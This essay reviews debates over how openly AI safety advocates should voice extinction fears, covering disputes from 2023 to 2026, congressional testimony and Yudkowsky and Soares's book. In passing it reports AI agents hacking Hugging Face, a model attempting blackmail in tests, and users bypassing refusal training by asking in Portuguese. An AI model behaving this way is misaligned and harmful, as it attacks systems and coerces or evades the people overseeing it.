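Both writers probably hoped for too much from the people in charge. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring "a decent slow-down", though she said she had little evidence for it. Five months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, and their companies kept building more capable models. Signing may fall short of the conviction she had in mind, but what followed suggests that goodwill, and even agreement about the danger, led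 to less restraint than either writer expected.

Past warnings also gave some people a reason for caution. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman set up OpenAI, the press presented it as an attempt to stop AI from destroying the world. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that early campaigners had never hidden their arguments. Yudkowsky had been on Sam Harris's podcast, and Nick Bostrom had appeared on Joe Rogan's and spoken to the British government. Looking back, the commenter was "really not sure" that telling people about the risk had been good, and was moderately pessimistic about future efforts unless campaigners aimed them carefully. Staying silent looks much better if warnings inspire people to build dangerous AI first. However, the main examples are rich technologists who could start an AI company, and voters and senators are much less likely to respond that way.

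### Leicht on advocacy after ChatGPT

Leicht judged restraint by the results of abandoning it. When he wrote in December 2024, SB 1047, the first attempt at a Californian AI safety law, had failed and left an energised opposition. President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but the Act was unpopular in the countries that mattered most to AI, and the French government seemed to have made obstructing safety efforts a priority. Only Britain looked fairly secure, because the new Labour government was mostly keeping its predecessor's commitments. Leicht doubted that this work had greatly improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by, say, 2028.

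He blamed much of this on timing. Advocates wanted rules for systems that did not yet exist, so the burdens would come immediately, while the benefits would come later and might go unnoticed. To justify such rules, they had to describe frightening possibilities. Their organisations usually hedged these claims carefully, but busy officials remembered the frightening part. Some policymakers came to see AI-assisted pathogens as a more urgent threat than the evidence justified. When further studies suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risks, advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility.

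Alliances also caused political problems for safety advocates. In Europe, advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but near the end they helped rescue the whole bill, and so became associated with a coalition that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill's supporters as people protecting their jobs. When advocates agreed with AI companies, as they did on some testing requirements, opponents accused them of helping the companies capture their regulators. Many of SB 1047's critics kept opposing it after its sponsors made substantial concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time.

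He would have spent the period after ChatGPT building up government bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, which test advanced models. They had gained expertise and respect while making few enemies, and he thought their advice would be influential when the risks became more concrete.

The institutes were a success, but they do not fit his argument well. They appeared after the public warnings of 2023, and he does not show that governments would have created them without those warnings. They were also exposed to politics, since he thought the American institute was vulnerable partly because of its connection with Biden's order. Nobody can tell how much of the opposition was provoked by advocates, because companies with a great deal of money at stake might have organised against any binding rule, whenever it came.

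Waiting for tangible danger also delays regulation. Leicht's list of things that did not yet exist included models that could assist large cyberattacks and agents that could deceive or escape their users. Nineteen months later, AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Green-Lowe estimates that even a bill with overwhelming support takes almost two and a half years to become a working regulation. On that estimate, advocates who had waited for such an incident would have got their rules near the end of 2028.

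Leicht assumed that risks would grow fairly smoothly and give people warning, and he conceded that his argument is less persuasive if they do not. He also wrote that if advocates believed 2023 was their only chance, they should arguably have "gone more all in". His disagreement with MIRI is therefore partly about how much time is left. His essay focuses on the two years after ChatGPT and barely covers the previous two decades, when the AI safety community had hardly any political alliances.

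### Campaigning and honesty

Some people defended restraint because they feared politics might corrupt the campaigners. One commenter on Grace's essay worried less about annoying AI developers than about the temptation to exaggerate or lie for power, and thought this would drive away high-integrity people.

A case from the following year shows how the slip can happen. The campaign group Control AI displayed a picture of Anthropic's Dario Amodei beside the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" at 10–25%. Control AI used the top of his range and changed catastrophe to extinction. The critic who pointed this out disclosed that they worked for an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded. Someone who had worked on the campaign replied that its staff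 constantly checked whether their claims were true, and that the AI safety people they had met in Washington had much weaker norms of honesty.

Discretion can damage trust too. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, from November 2023, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone and OliviaJ discussed how open people in AI policy should be. OliviaJ had spent about half a year at Conjecture, an AI safety company whose staff launched Control AI, and had since moved to Washington. She had heard secondhand of at least one congressional office that took somebody less seriously after hearing about extinction. Other staffers had told her that the subject would be poorly received, but cited no specific evidence. Habryka worried more that if officials found that people in AI safety had been hiding their connections with one another, the reaction would resemble McCarthyism, especially after the collapse of FTX,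 the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent effective altruist.

Her evidence is a secondhand report and some staffers' opinions, and his is a prediction. Neither shows whether discretion or candour damages credibility more. But a defender of restraint who counts the credibility that campaigners lose also has to count the credibility that concealment puts at risk.

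### Wrong about governments, or wrong to keep quiet?

Critics of the old approach say its supporters wrongly predicted that governments and the public would ignore the danger or respond uselessly. They also say the supporters should not have stayed quiet when that prediction might be mistaken. Even if the prediction was wrong, staying quiet may have been reasonable, because a decision can be sensible on the evidence available and still turn out badly.

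In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka argued that holding back had been a bad decision. He said that for about five years the people working on governance had usually been the loudest in telling others to avoid the media and talk less about extinction. He thought the public statements of 2023 had moved policy and could have come at least a year earlier, perhaps even in 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were taking an interest. He also offered a rival account in which everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and anyone who spoke sooner would have been "laughed out of the room". OliviaJ leaned towards that account. She was glad others had spoken up in 2023, but was not convinced they could have done so before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared.

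A commenter on Grace's essay described an episode that supports her view. According to the commenter, President Obama asked his science advisers near the end of his term, around 2016, what to make of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He concluded that he did not need to pay attention to it because the threat was not immediate. The commenter inferred that advocates needed to win over experts before they could win over governments. But this is only one episode, and it involved a president asking advisers about a book, without public pressure.

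A commenter on the 2023 dialogue who disclosed working at OpenAI wrote that "doomers", meaning the researchers most certain of catastrophe, had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT". The commenter had predicted this in discussions with Yudkowsky and others, and thought the doomers should learn more from the error than they had. The commenter believed they trusted their own detailed theories too much, and that this might also explain why they expected AI to improve very suddenly and gave catastrophe such high odds.

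One person who had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme admitted they had been generally pessimistic about policy from around 2018 to 2021. They had since resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works unless he backed them with a clear model. But they added that "it remains to be seen what the right level of pessimism was", because governments might still take measures that were "actively catastrophically counter-productive".

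The same person defended the decision. In those years they had mainly objected that they knew of no policy that seemed to help, and that effective altruists were seeking positions of power without noticing that they had no policies to carry out. They still basically stood by that objection, and would have been happier if people entering government had admitted that they were putting off the question of which policies to pursue. This is the most coherent defence of restraint in the exchange. Even if its author was wrong about how governments would react, they could still have been right not to lobby, because they had no policy to propose.

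Soares conceded less about the forecast. In Habryka and Soares's *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a conversation after Britain's AI summit of November 2023, he said governments were giving the issue more lip service than he had predicted. He thought this had roughly doubled humanity's chances, "from ~0% to ~0%". He had always allowed for a response as ineffectual as that of America's Uranium Committee, which preceded the Manhattan Project, and he now saw about that. Habryka was more hopeful, thinking regulation might give humanity ten extra years. Soares agreed that ten years were worth having, but said the plans he found promising needed thirty to fifty.

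His view weakens the OpenAI commenter's inference. The summit showed that governments would discuss the danger, but not yet that they would restrain anybody, so someone who had predicted talk without action could claim to have been right so far. His view also explains how MIRI could turn to politics two months later with so little optimism. Bourgon, who announced the turn, conceded that the forecast had been bad but did not concede that the decision had been.

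Almost nobody in these discussions admits to making a bad decision. Habryka came closest when he wrote that "we" could have spoken sooner, though he attributed the delay to a strategy that favoured goodwill among AI companies and officials. Grace called the community's neglect of slowing AI an error, and Leicht thought advocates may have erred in the opposite direction after ChatGPT's release.

A stronger criticism of the decision, though a narrower one, is that people who feared the public would laugh could have checked. Grace's evidence was anecdotal. She had talked about AI risk with many Uber drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist, and could not remember having trouble with any stranger. A commenter on her essay offered the services of Rethink Priorities, a research group that runs opinion polls, for a proper survey. Polls are limited here because people who have never thought about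 a subject tend to make up an opinion on the spot, and another commenter wanted any survey to include the opposing arguments. Still, testing a few messages on a few thousand people would have put very little of the credibility that the community was trying to protect at risk.

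## Did safety organisations play down their fears? The dispute of April 2026

Critics of the old restraint mostly complain about what the AI safety community failed to do, such as lobby, campaign or even commission a poll. In April 2026 Rob Bensinger made a more personal accusation on X, writing that some of the community's most influential members had managed other people's impressions instead of saying what they believed. Bensinger has spent 13 years at MIRI, where he works on communications, but he was speaking for himself. Scott Alexander replied on X, and the dispute then moved to LessWrong, where Buck Shlegeris criticised both men and Oliver Habryka partly defended Bensinger.

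Several of them had something at stake. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, and Habryka's organisation had lost much of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

### Bensinger's accusation

Bensinger had said that effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have reduced the danger from AI, and somebody asked him what the harmful part was. He first named the movement's role in supplying money and staff to two leading AI companies. He then described a set of attitudes that he attributed above all to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and people around Open Philanthropy:

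- AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but a good scientist should not speculate about dangers that nobody can observe yet, partly because speculation costs credibility and influence.
- People should assume that alignment is manageable until somebody proves it isn't, but also assume that governments cannot coordinate until somebody proves they can.
- Worried people should play down their concerns to avoid looking like alarmists, build up influence, and save it for an important opportunity.

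Nobody had endorsed these beliefs in such words. Bensinger later explained that he had deliberately phrased them to expose their flaws.

The double standard about proof is the easiest part of the dispute for outsiders to assess. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence or enforced a worldwide halt, so confidence about either must rest on argument and analogy. Anyone who dismisses arguments that alignment will fail on the grounds that arguments about AI have a poor record should also distrust arguments that a treaty will fail. Katja Grace objected to a similar double standard in 2022.

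He also accused effective altruists of opportunistically using "Modest Epistemology", the practice of giving heavy weight to what other informed people think. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy practises it, but he has also published the gloomier view he reaches on his own, so he is a poor example of someone using it to hide his views.

Bensinger thought ordinary scientists would have handled the subject better because they are bad at political games and tend to say what worries them. Gretta Duleba had made a milder version of the charge in MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, and Nate Soares had urged people to speak about the danger with more courage.

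### Alexander's reply

Alexander thought the accusation was false. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had published a 50% estimate of doom and said he constantly told people, "I think this is a terrifying situation." He had added that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI development until developers could make a strong case for safety. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished the world had five to ten more years before human-level AI. Neither had called the situation hopeless without a pause, and Alexander said this was because neither believed it was.

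Alexander defended Open Philanthropy's careful phrasing as sensible. He said people often told him that his writing had persuaded them to take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off. He also thought Amodei's essays sometimes seemed inconsistent because Amodei wanted to convey the danger while signalling that he was not "one of those MIRI people". This defence concedes part of the charge, because a writer who adjusts his account of a danger to avoid being associated with an unpopular group is managing impressions, even if every sentence is true.

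In his answer, Bensinger objected to treating the alarming quotations as an achievement, though he did not dispute that they existed. Amodei had given his 25% figure on stage because somebody asked him, and few people outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant. Anthropic had never put a warning in plain language on its front page or asked visitors to write to Congress. Bensinger proposed judging the company by the average of its public statements, with each weighted by how visible the company tried to make it. He thought a company building something so dangerous had to meet a much higher standard than an ordinary firm or OpenAI.

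Alexander judged candour by whether any of a company's leaders had ever stated their fears in public, while Bensinger judged it by whether an ordinary person who followed the company would learn of them.

### Did MIRI help start the race?

Alexander also wanted critics of careful phrasing to begin by admitting that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems". By his account, it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, got Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI, and spread excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI had told investors that AI would be enormously powerful and would then destroy the world, and they had paid more attention to the first claim. He argued that a more strategic MIRI might have foreseen this.

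Bensinger called the story a myth that people repeat because it is funny and because Altman is good at spreading stories that help him. He did not think MIRI had sped up AI overall, or at least not by much. He said that avoiding messages that could shorten the time to powerful AI had been one of MIRI's main preoccupations for more than twenty years, and that this had constrained everything he wrote there.

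The history of DeepMind supports Alexander's narrower claim. In 2010, DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg reached Peter Thiel, an investor who had also donated to MIRI, through the circle around MIRI's Singularity Summit. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first large backers. But a company needs much more than an introduction. Legg had already written his thesis on superintelligence, and nobody can say whether the founders would have found another investor a few months later.

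The main evidence about OpenAI comes from Altman, who wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knows his own motives better than Bensinger does, but he was teasing a prominent critic of his company, so he had reason to exaggerate. Musk's interest came partly through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he recommended publicly in 2014. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's ideas but worked at Oxford. OpenAI's founders also wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014.

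MIRI's early publicity therefore probably helped some founders and investors find the subject and one another. Alexander's stronger claim doesn't follow, because modern AI also required advances in neural networks and much cheaper computing power, and MIRI supplied neither. MIRI's later secrecy about its research does little to support Bensinger's side, because both companies already existed when the secrecy began.

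Shlegeris thought Alexander's point quite unfair. Habryka noted that Alexander had been writing about AI at nearly the same time and would share any blame. He found it absurd to hold MIRI responsible for DeepMind in a post that also defended putting so many of the community's people into Anthropic. Bensinger recalled that when MIRI privately doubted OpenAI, others told it to support Altman and Musk because, they said, Hassabis was untrustworthy. He thought Open Philanthropy's later bet on OpenAI was a disaster.

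### The portfolio argument

Alexander wrote that he had no better plan than to try a portfolio of desperate strategies and hope that one worked. He supported MIRI's campaign for a halt as one of them, but thought MIRI and some people at PauseAI were trying to sabotage the others to force everyone into their own plan.

Suppose five strategies each have an independent 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which is why a portfolio is attractive. Now suppose one of the five, such as joining the AI companies, speeds up the race enough to halve the chances of the other four. The total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95⁴, or about 27%. Dropping that strategy would be safer, because the other four alone would have a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of success.

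The numbers are invented, but they show where Alexander and Bensinger disagreed. Alexander thought MIRI's attacks were harming the other strategies, while Bensinger thought Anthropic's conduct was harming them. A PauseAI volunteer who joined the discussion also favoured many separate bets with low odds, so someone can support a portfolio of strategies without sharing Alexander's view of Anthropic.

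Alexander argued that without safety-minded people in the industry, the leading developers would be xAI, Meta and OpenAI, none with a serious alignment team. Keeping such people out might have delayed AI by a couple of years, but he thought the delay would have been pointless because society becomes alert to the danger only as it approaches. His argument assumes that alertness depends only on AI progress. Campaigners believe they can raise it directly, and if they are right, the delay would have had some value because they could have used the extra time to campaign.

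Habryka imagined that the more than 200 worried people who went to Anthropic could instead have produced draft treaties, briefings for Congress, and books and films for every kind of audience. He also disputed that the field was managing its portfolio well, since many people he and Alexander both respected had recently concluded that it had badly neglected direct advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe's staff count supports him on the imbalance, with far more researchers than advocates, but it can't show how well those 200 people would have done as advocates.

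Alexander counted Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, among the benefits because he believed Sutskever was sincerely frightened and had $50 billion for a secret alignment project. One commenter who generally sided with Alexander replied that the company had published nothing about how it would advance alignment and, as far as the commenter knew, had not hired anyone known for careful work on safety. If the commenter is right, Alexander was counting another competitor in the AI race as a benefit to safety.

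Bensinger asked how his posts could sabotage anybody. He doubted that a researcher at Anthropic would give up because a MIRI employee had criticised the company. Amodei had opened his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, by criticising views like MIRI's, and had warned that pessimism about alignment could be self-fulfilling. Bensinger replied that pessimism about an agreement with China could be self-fulfilling too. He did not see why Alexander called MIRI's criticism betrayal but Amodei's cooperation.

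### Whom did the description fit?

Shlegeris mainly objected that both men had lumped together people with very different beliefs. He distinguished Anthropic's leaders from the researchers who had worked on misaligned AI at Open Philanthropy around 2022, among them Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. None of those researchers still worked there.

Shlegeris thought Bensinger had given a reasonable, simplified account of how Anthropic's leaders felt about speculation, and he found it somewhat reasonable to accuse the company of the double standard about proof. But Open Philanthropy's researchers had spent years thinking in detail about dangers that nobody could yet observe, and Shlegeris said they had never pressed him to play down his concerns. He had often discussed with people whether MIRI should have more influence, and the main argument against it was that MIRI's beliefs were mistaken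 and its communication partly incompetent, rather than that it was open about high risk.

He also thought Amodei sincerely put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, a view Shlegeris considered indefensible. That is compatible with Amodei's 25% estimate, which also covers other ways things could go badly. Alexander suggested that Amodei was more worried about something like a permanent dictatorship. If Amodei fears AI takeover less than MIRI does, Bensinger's accusation is much harder to support.

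Habryka thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people. He found the post somewhat unfair, but thought it described Anthropic's leadership reasonably accurately, along with what he guessed Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism believed. He argued that these people held the power, whatever former researchers thought. He estimated that about 55% of effective altruism's safety workforce, weighted by talent, worked at Anthropic. Another commenter doubted the figure and pointed out that people in these circles often work together, or marry, without sharing each other's views. Habryka's talent weights are his own judgements, so the estimate is weak evidence even about where people work.

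Habryka went further and said that Cotra had expressed attitudes closer to those Bensinger described a few years earlier. A commenter who remembered no such statements asked ChatGPT to search Cotra's writing. It found caveats, such as her request that people not widely share a draft report on AI timelines in a simplified form. According to ChatGPT, she had also worried that a polished version might attract more interest in building powerful AI. Neither the request nor the worry is an attempt to look less alarmist. Habryka said the search had not been thorough and was about 75% confident that Cotra's statements existed in writing, but he did not produce them.

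Bensinger had previously misread Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a conversation that Bensinger posted, Shlegeris asked him about MacAskill, whom Bensinger had taken to be fairly content with how AI development was going. Shlegeris thought MacAskill considered the companies reckless and put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, which MacAskill regarded as far too high. Shlegeris added that people at MIRI often mistake a reason to expect a good outcome for a claim that a plan guarantees one. The episode is a reason not to infer from a calm tone that someone is hiding their fears.

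### What each of them took back

The participants made more concessions than most people do in online quarrels:

- Bensinger apologised for seeming to condemn all of Open Philanthropy's past and present staff, and called his phrase about Amodei and the cluster "needlessly confusing and sloppy". He accepted that many of the staff had very reasonable views. He also agreed that his remark about governments being quick to ban things was too glib if anyone took it to mean that banning superintelligence would be easy. He was unsure how much of the culture he disliked came from Open Philanthropy, from Oxford or from MIRI itself.
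- Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had assumed that when several communications staff said the same thing, they were speaking for the institute, and Yudkowsky had told him they were not. He now aimed the complaint at PauseAI, Bensinger and "maybe sort of Eliezer", and he conceded that Amodei was "slightly being a jerk" in distancing himself from MIRI.
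- Habryka admitted that he had misunderstood Alexander's remark about gaining a couple of years, which he had taken to be about a brief pause. He disagreed just as strongly with what Alexander had meant.

Bensinger stood by the central charge and still saw an "egregious candor gap" between Anthropic's usual statements and the most frightening paragraphs of Amodei's essay. He also accused the company of lying about whether its safety policy was binding and about its intention not to speed up AI progress. Those two accusations concern broken promises, so someone could accept them and still think Amodei had been honest about his fears.

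Alexander told Shlegeris that he accepted most of his criticisms, but he did not specifically retract what he had said about MIRI and DeepMind.

### What they told Congress and what they said elsewhere

People who soften their message for political reasons are likely to do it most when speaking to politicians. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have testified to Congress, so readers can compare their testimony with what they said to other audiences.

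Amodei appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. According to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, he divided the risks into short-term ones, such as bias and misinformation, medium-term misuse of AI with scientific skills, and long-term threats from the models themselves. In his written testimony he called the long-term risks "at least potentially real". He thought their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard for policymakers to approach and suggested practising on more immediate dangers. In the same year he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, which a senator would not have guessed from the phrase "potentially real" alone.

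That is the best evidence for Bensinger's charge, but the rest of Amodei's testimony was alarming. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports that he told the same panel that AI was much closer to overtaking human intelligence than people had expected, and that malicious people might use it to make biological weapons. He also reminded the senators that he had signed the extinction statement two months earlier. His 10–25% may have included weapons and other misuse. He gave the danger of AI takeover less prominence than MIRI wanted, and it is hard to see how that danger could be distant if the systems that would cause it were arriving sooner than expected.

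Bensinger quoted the "distant" passage and complained that Amodei was making the same misleading omissions two years after Bensinger had criticised Clark for them in 2024. But the passage dates from 2023, so Bensinger needs the January 2026 essay to show that Amodei ignored the criticism.

Amodei wrote that essay to alarm people. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he thought governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong, and wanted AI leaders and officials to be candid. Lockwood, who posted excerpts with comments, quotes him as believing that competition crowds out safety work and that "the only solution is legislation". Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, still thought Amodei had given the impression that Anthropic had alignment under control. He also thought readers who skimmed might not realise Amodei meant that most people could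 die. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was trying to help while attacking anyone who spoke too plainly.

The essay's policy proposals were also modest given how frightening its diagnosis was. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, observed that Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years but wanted to start with transparency laws for companies and add stricter rules later. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a transparency law. Hashim also noted that Amodei sometimes defended this sequence as wise and sometimes as all that was politically possible, so readers cannot tell whether it was his preferred policy or a compromise.

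Clark's statements differ mainly in emphasis. In June 2025 he spoke to a House committee about competition with China, at a hearing whose title included the claim that American AI "must lead". His two main points in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) were that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". When a congressman asked about tests in which Anthropic's model had attempted blackmail, Clark tried to reassure him, although the thezvi post *Congress Asks Better Questions* shows that some committee members were already frightened. The senior Democrat had opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning about a rogue AI army.

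In a speech he shared that October, Clark compared humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light comes on, the creatures are real. *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* (2025) describes how the speech annoyed the White House. Clark led with national competition when addressing Congress and with fear when addressing people interested in AI. He did raise safety with Congress, and any competent witness adapts to a committee's subject, but Bensinger argued that lawmakers were the people who most needed to hear the frightening version.

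Karnofsky is the hardest of the three to accuse of playing down his fears. Bensinger said he had not mainly had Karnofsky's public statements in mind, though he faulted Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic for abandoning core safety commitments. Habryka thought that ten years earlier Karnofsky had been closer to the attitudes in the post. But Karnofsky's public forecast in 2016 of how soon AI might transform the world was bold for its time. He now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, so he has little to gain by saying he would prefer a pause.

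### Telling sincere disagreement from self-censorship

Amodei's later statements offer a partial test. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Both happened after the April dispute, so his change of mind does not suggest that he had been hiding a wish to slow down. He also wrote that pausing had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from such weak models. This fits what he told the senators that year, although he wrote it with hindsight.

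In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. "Undesirable" matters more, because somebody who secretly wanted a halt but thought it politically hopeless would only need to call it infeasible. Amodei said he would not want a halt even if it were possible, because he believed companies could build AI safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

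Evidence that he means what he says does not rule out bias. A man whose company depends on building AI has a strong motive to believe that it can be built safely.

Amodei's interviews remain ambiguous. In September he told CBS that the industry had lied to people for too long, and the broadcaster used the remark in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). When the interviewer asked whether AI might really kill everyone in the near future, he talked about people trying to make biological weapons with AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Bensinger could call that an evasion of the takeover question, but someone who really worried more about misuse than takeover, as Shlegeris believes Amodei does, might also answer that way.

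People who speak plainly about their fears risk being attacked for it, which gives them a motive to soften what they say. The following month, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). But having a motive doesn't prove that anyone softened their statements, and Amodei had evidently decided by then to accept the risk of criticism.

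Private records from the time would be much better evidence. If Amodei rated the danger of takeover far higher in his emails from July 2023 than he did before the Senate, or if an editor cut a stronger warning from his testimony to protect the company's standing, Bensinger would have a strong case. Matching private and public estimates would support Alexander. The reason for any cut would also matter, because someone might withhold a forecast for fear of encouraging AI developers, a worry Cotra apparently had.

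Researchers could also survey staff at Anthropic and Coefficient Giving anonymously and compare the answers with what the same groups say under their own names. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers publicly warned of human extinction in September 2026, so some people there held starker views than those in a typical company announcement, but two people are too few to show how common those views are. A useful survey would ask separately what governments should do and what they could be persuaded to do, the distinction Greenblatt wanted Amodei to draw.

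Somebody could also measure Bensinger's weighted average by collecting a year of Anthropic's posts, advertisements, interviews and testimony, estimating the audience for each, and recording which ones plainly mention that AI might kill people. Nobody in the dispute tried this. The result would show how well the company informed the public, but a low score could come from optimism as easily as from fear of looking alarmist.

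Habryka's most serious claim was that Coefficient Giving's funding decisions had largely been an attempt to punish people who did not communicate as strategically as Dustin Moskovitz wanted. Shlegeris thought this was a poor summary, though he regretted that the funder had dropped Habryka's organisation. Grantees have reasons to remember events selectively, whether they kept their funding or lost it. The funder's internal notes on the grants it ended would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether staff had objected to what an organisation believed or to its saying so in public.

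## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: does a blunt message work?

The people who argued in April 2026 about softened warnings had little evidence of how audiences react to blunt ones. MIRI had tried a blunt warning in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the short book for general readers that MIRI had planned in its 2024 communications strategy. Its subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they were not exaggerating for effect.

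### The argument and the policy

The full claim has a condition that the title leaves out. As MIRI (2025) quoted it in a fundraising appeal, everybody on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and today's understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this in four steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. An automatic process adjusts a neural network until it performs well, and nobody knows in detail how it does so.
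2. Training a system to behave well doesn't make it want what its trainers want. Nobody watching human evolution could easily have predicted that people would come to love ice cream, and the authors expect a mature AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict.
3. A superintelligence with strange preferences would have no reason to keep people alive, because a world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to satisfy them.
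4. Engineers can't solve the problem by trial and error. They can study weak AI safely, but once a system is strong enough to kill everyone, their methods have to work the first time.

The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. Its maker, Galvanic, leaves it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English, its thinking drifts away from human concepts, and the tricks that kept earlier models under control stop working. The book also gives a small real example of this kind of failure. In 2022 companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

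Yudkowsky and Soares want governments everywhere to make it illegal for companies to keep developing AI as they have been. Under their proposed treaty, states would gather AI chips into monitored sites, ban research that makes AI more capable and, if necessary, disable rogue data centres.

The most disputed detail in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is its suggestion that international monitoring should begin when somebody has more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Some readers took this for a ban on owning more than eight, which Bensinger called a straw man. He explained that above that number, other countries would start checking that the owner wasn't using the chips to get closer to superintelligence. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips, cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, so monitoring would start at roughly $240,000 worth of specialised hardware and wouldn't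 affect home computers.

That threshold is still extremely low for the industry, since a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review in *Asterisk*, traces Yudkowsky and Soares's plans for chips partly to their belief that an AI able to improve its own code would depend much less on hardware. A reader who doubts this will find such a low threshold hard to justify.

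The book has a large online supplement, which answers readers' questions at greater length. MIRI also published an annotated draft treaty there when the book came out.

### Soares on courage

Soares had defended this style of communication a few months before the book appeared, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people, especially those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". He argued mainly that listeners take cues from the speaker. They tend to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and they are more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He added that nobody needs to sound like a crank, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the field's most cited researchers have expressed the same worry.

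He described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and he thought this could begin within three years.

Soares also disagreed with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The friend thought the bill's defeat proved Soares wrong, since a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares thought it had failed partly because it was too mild. Politicians saw an ordinary dispute about regulating an industry, and he thought a bill asking for annual reports looked "fishy" coming from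 people who said everyone might die. He admitted that they had each taken the defeat as support for what they already believed.

The supplement contains a longer case against raising milder issues in place of extinction. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons:

- People are good at noticing when someone is arguing about a secondary issue for strategic reasons, and they stop trusting that person.
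- The caution is probably unnecessary, because frank conversations with officials have gone better than attempts to redirect them to subjects such as deepfakes.
- Measures against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the main one.

Some readers took Soares to be recommending rudeness. He later clarified, in a message that Bensinger posted, that he wanted people to try plainly naming the problem they think most important, "even once", without signalling that the belief is shameful. He said a speaker can do that politely by telling a senator that they can work together where their interests overlap, even if they disagree. He thought courage and politeness were nearly independent. He had also acknowledged that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and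 can cause a backlash.

The clarification makes his advice easier to accept, but his evidence for it is weak. He could not share the details of most private dinners, and the guests had agreed to dine with somebody from MIRI. He also reported that none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would yet endorse it publicly. They evidently still saw some risk in being associated with it, even though they had responded well to plain talk themselves.

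### Endorsements, sales and reviews

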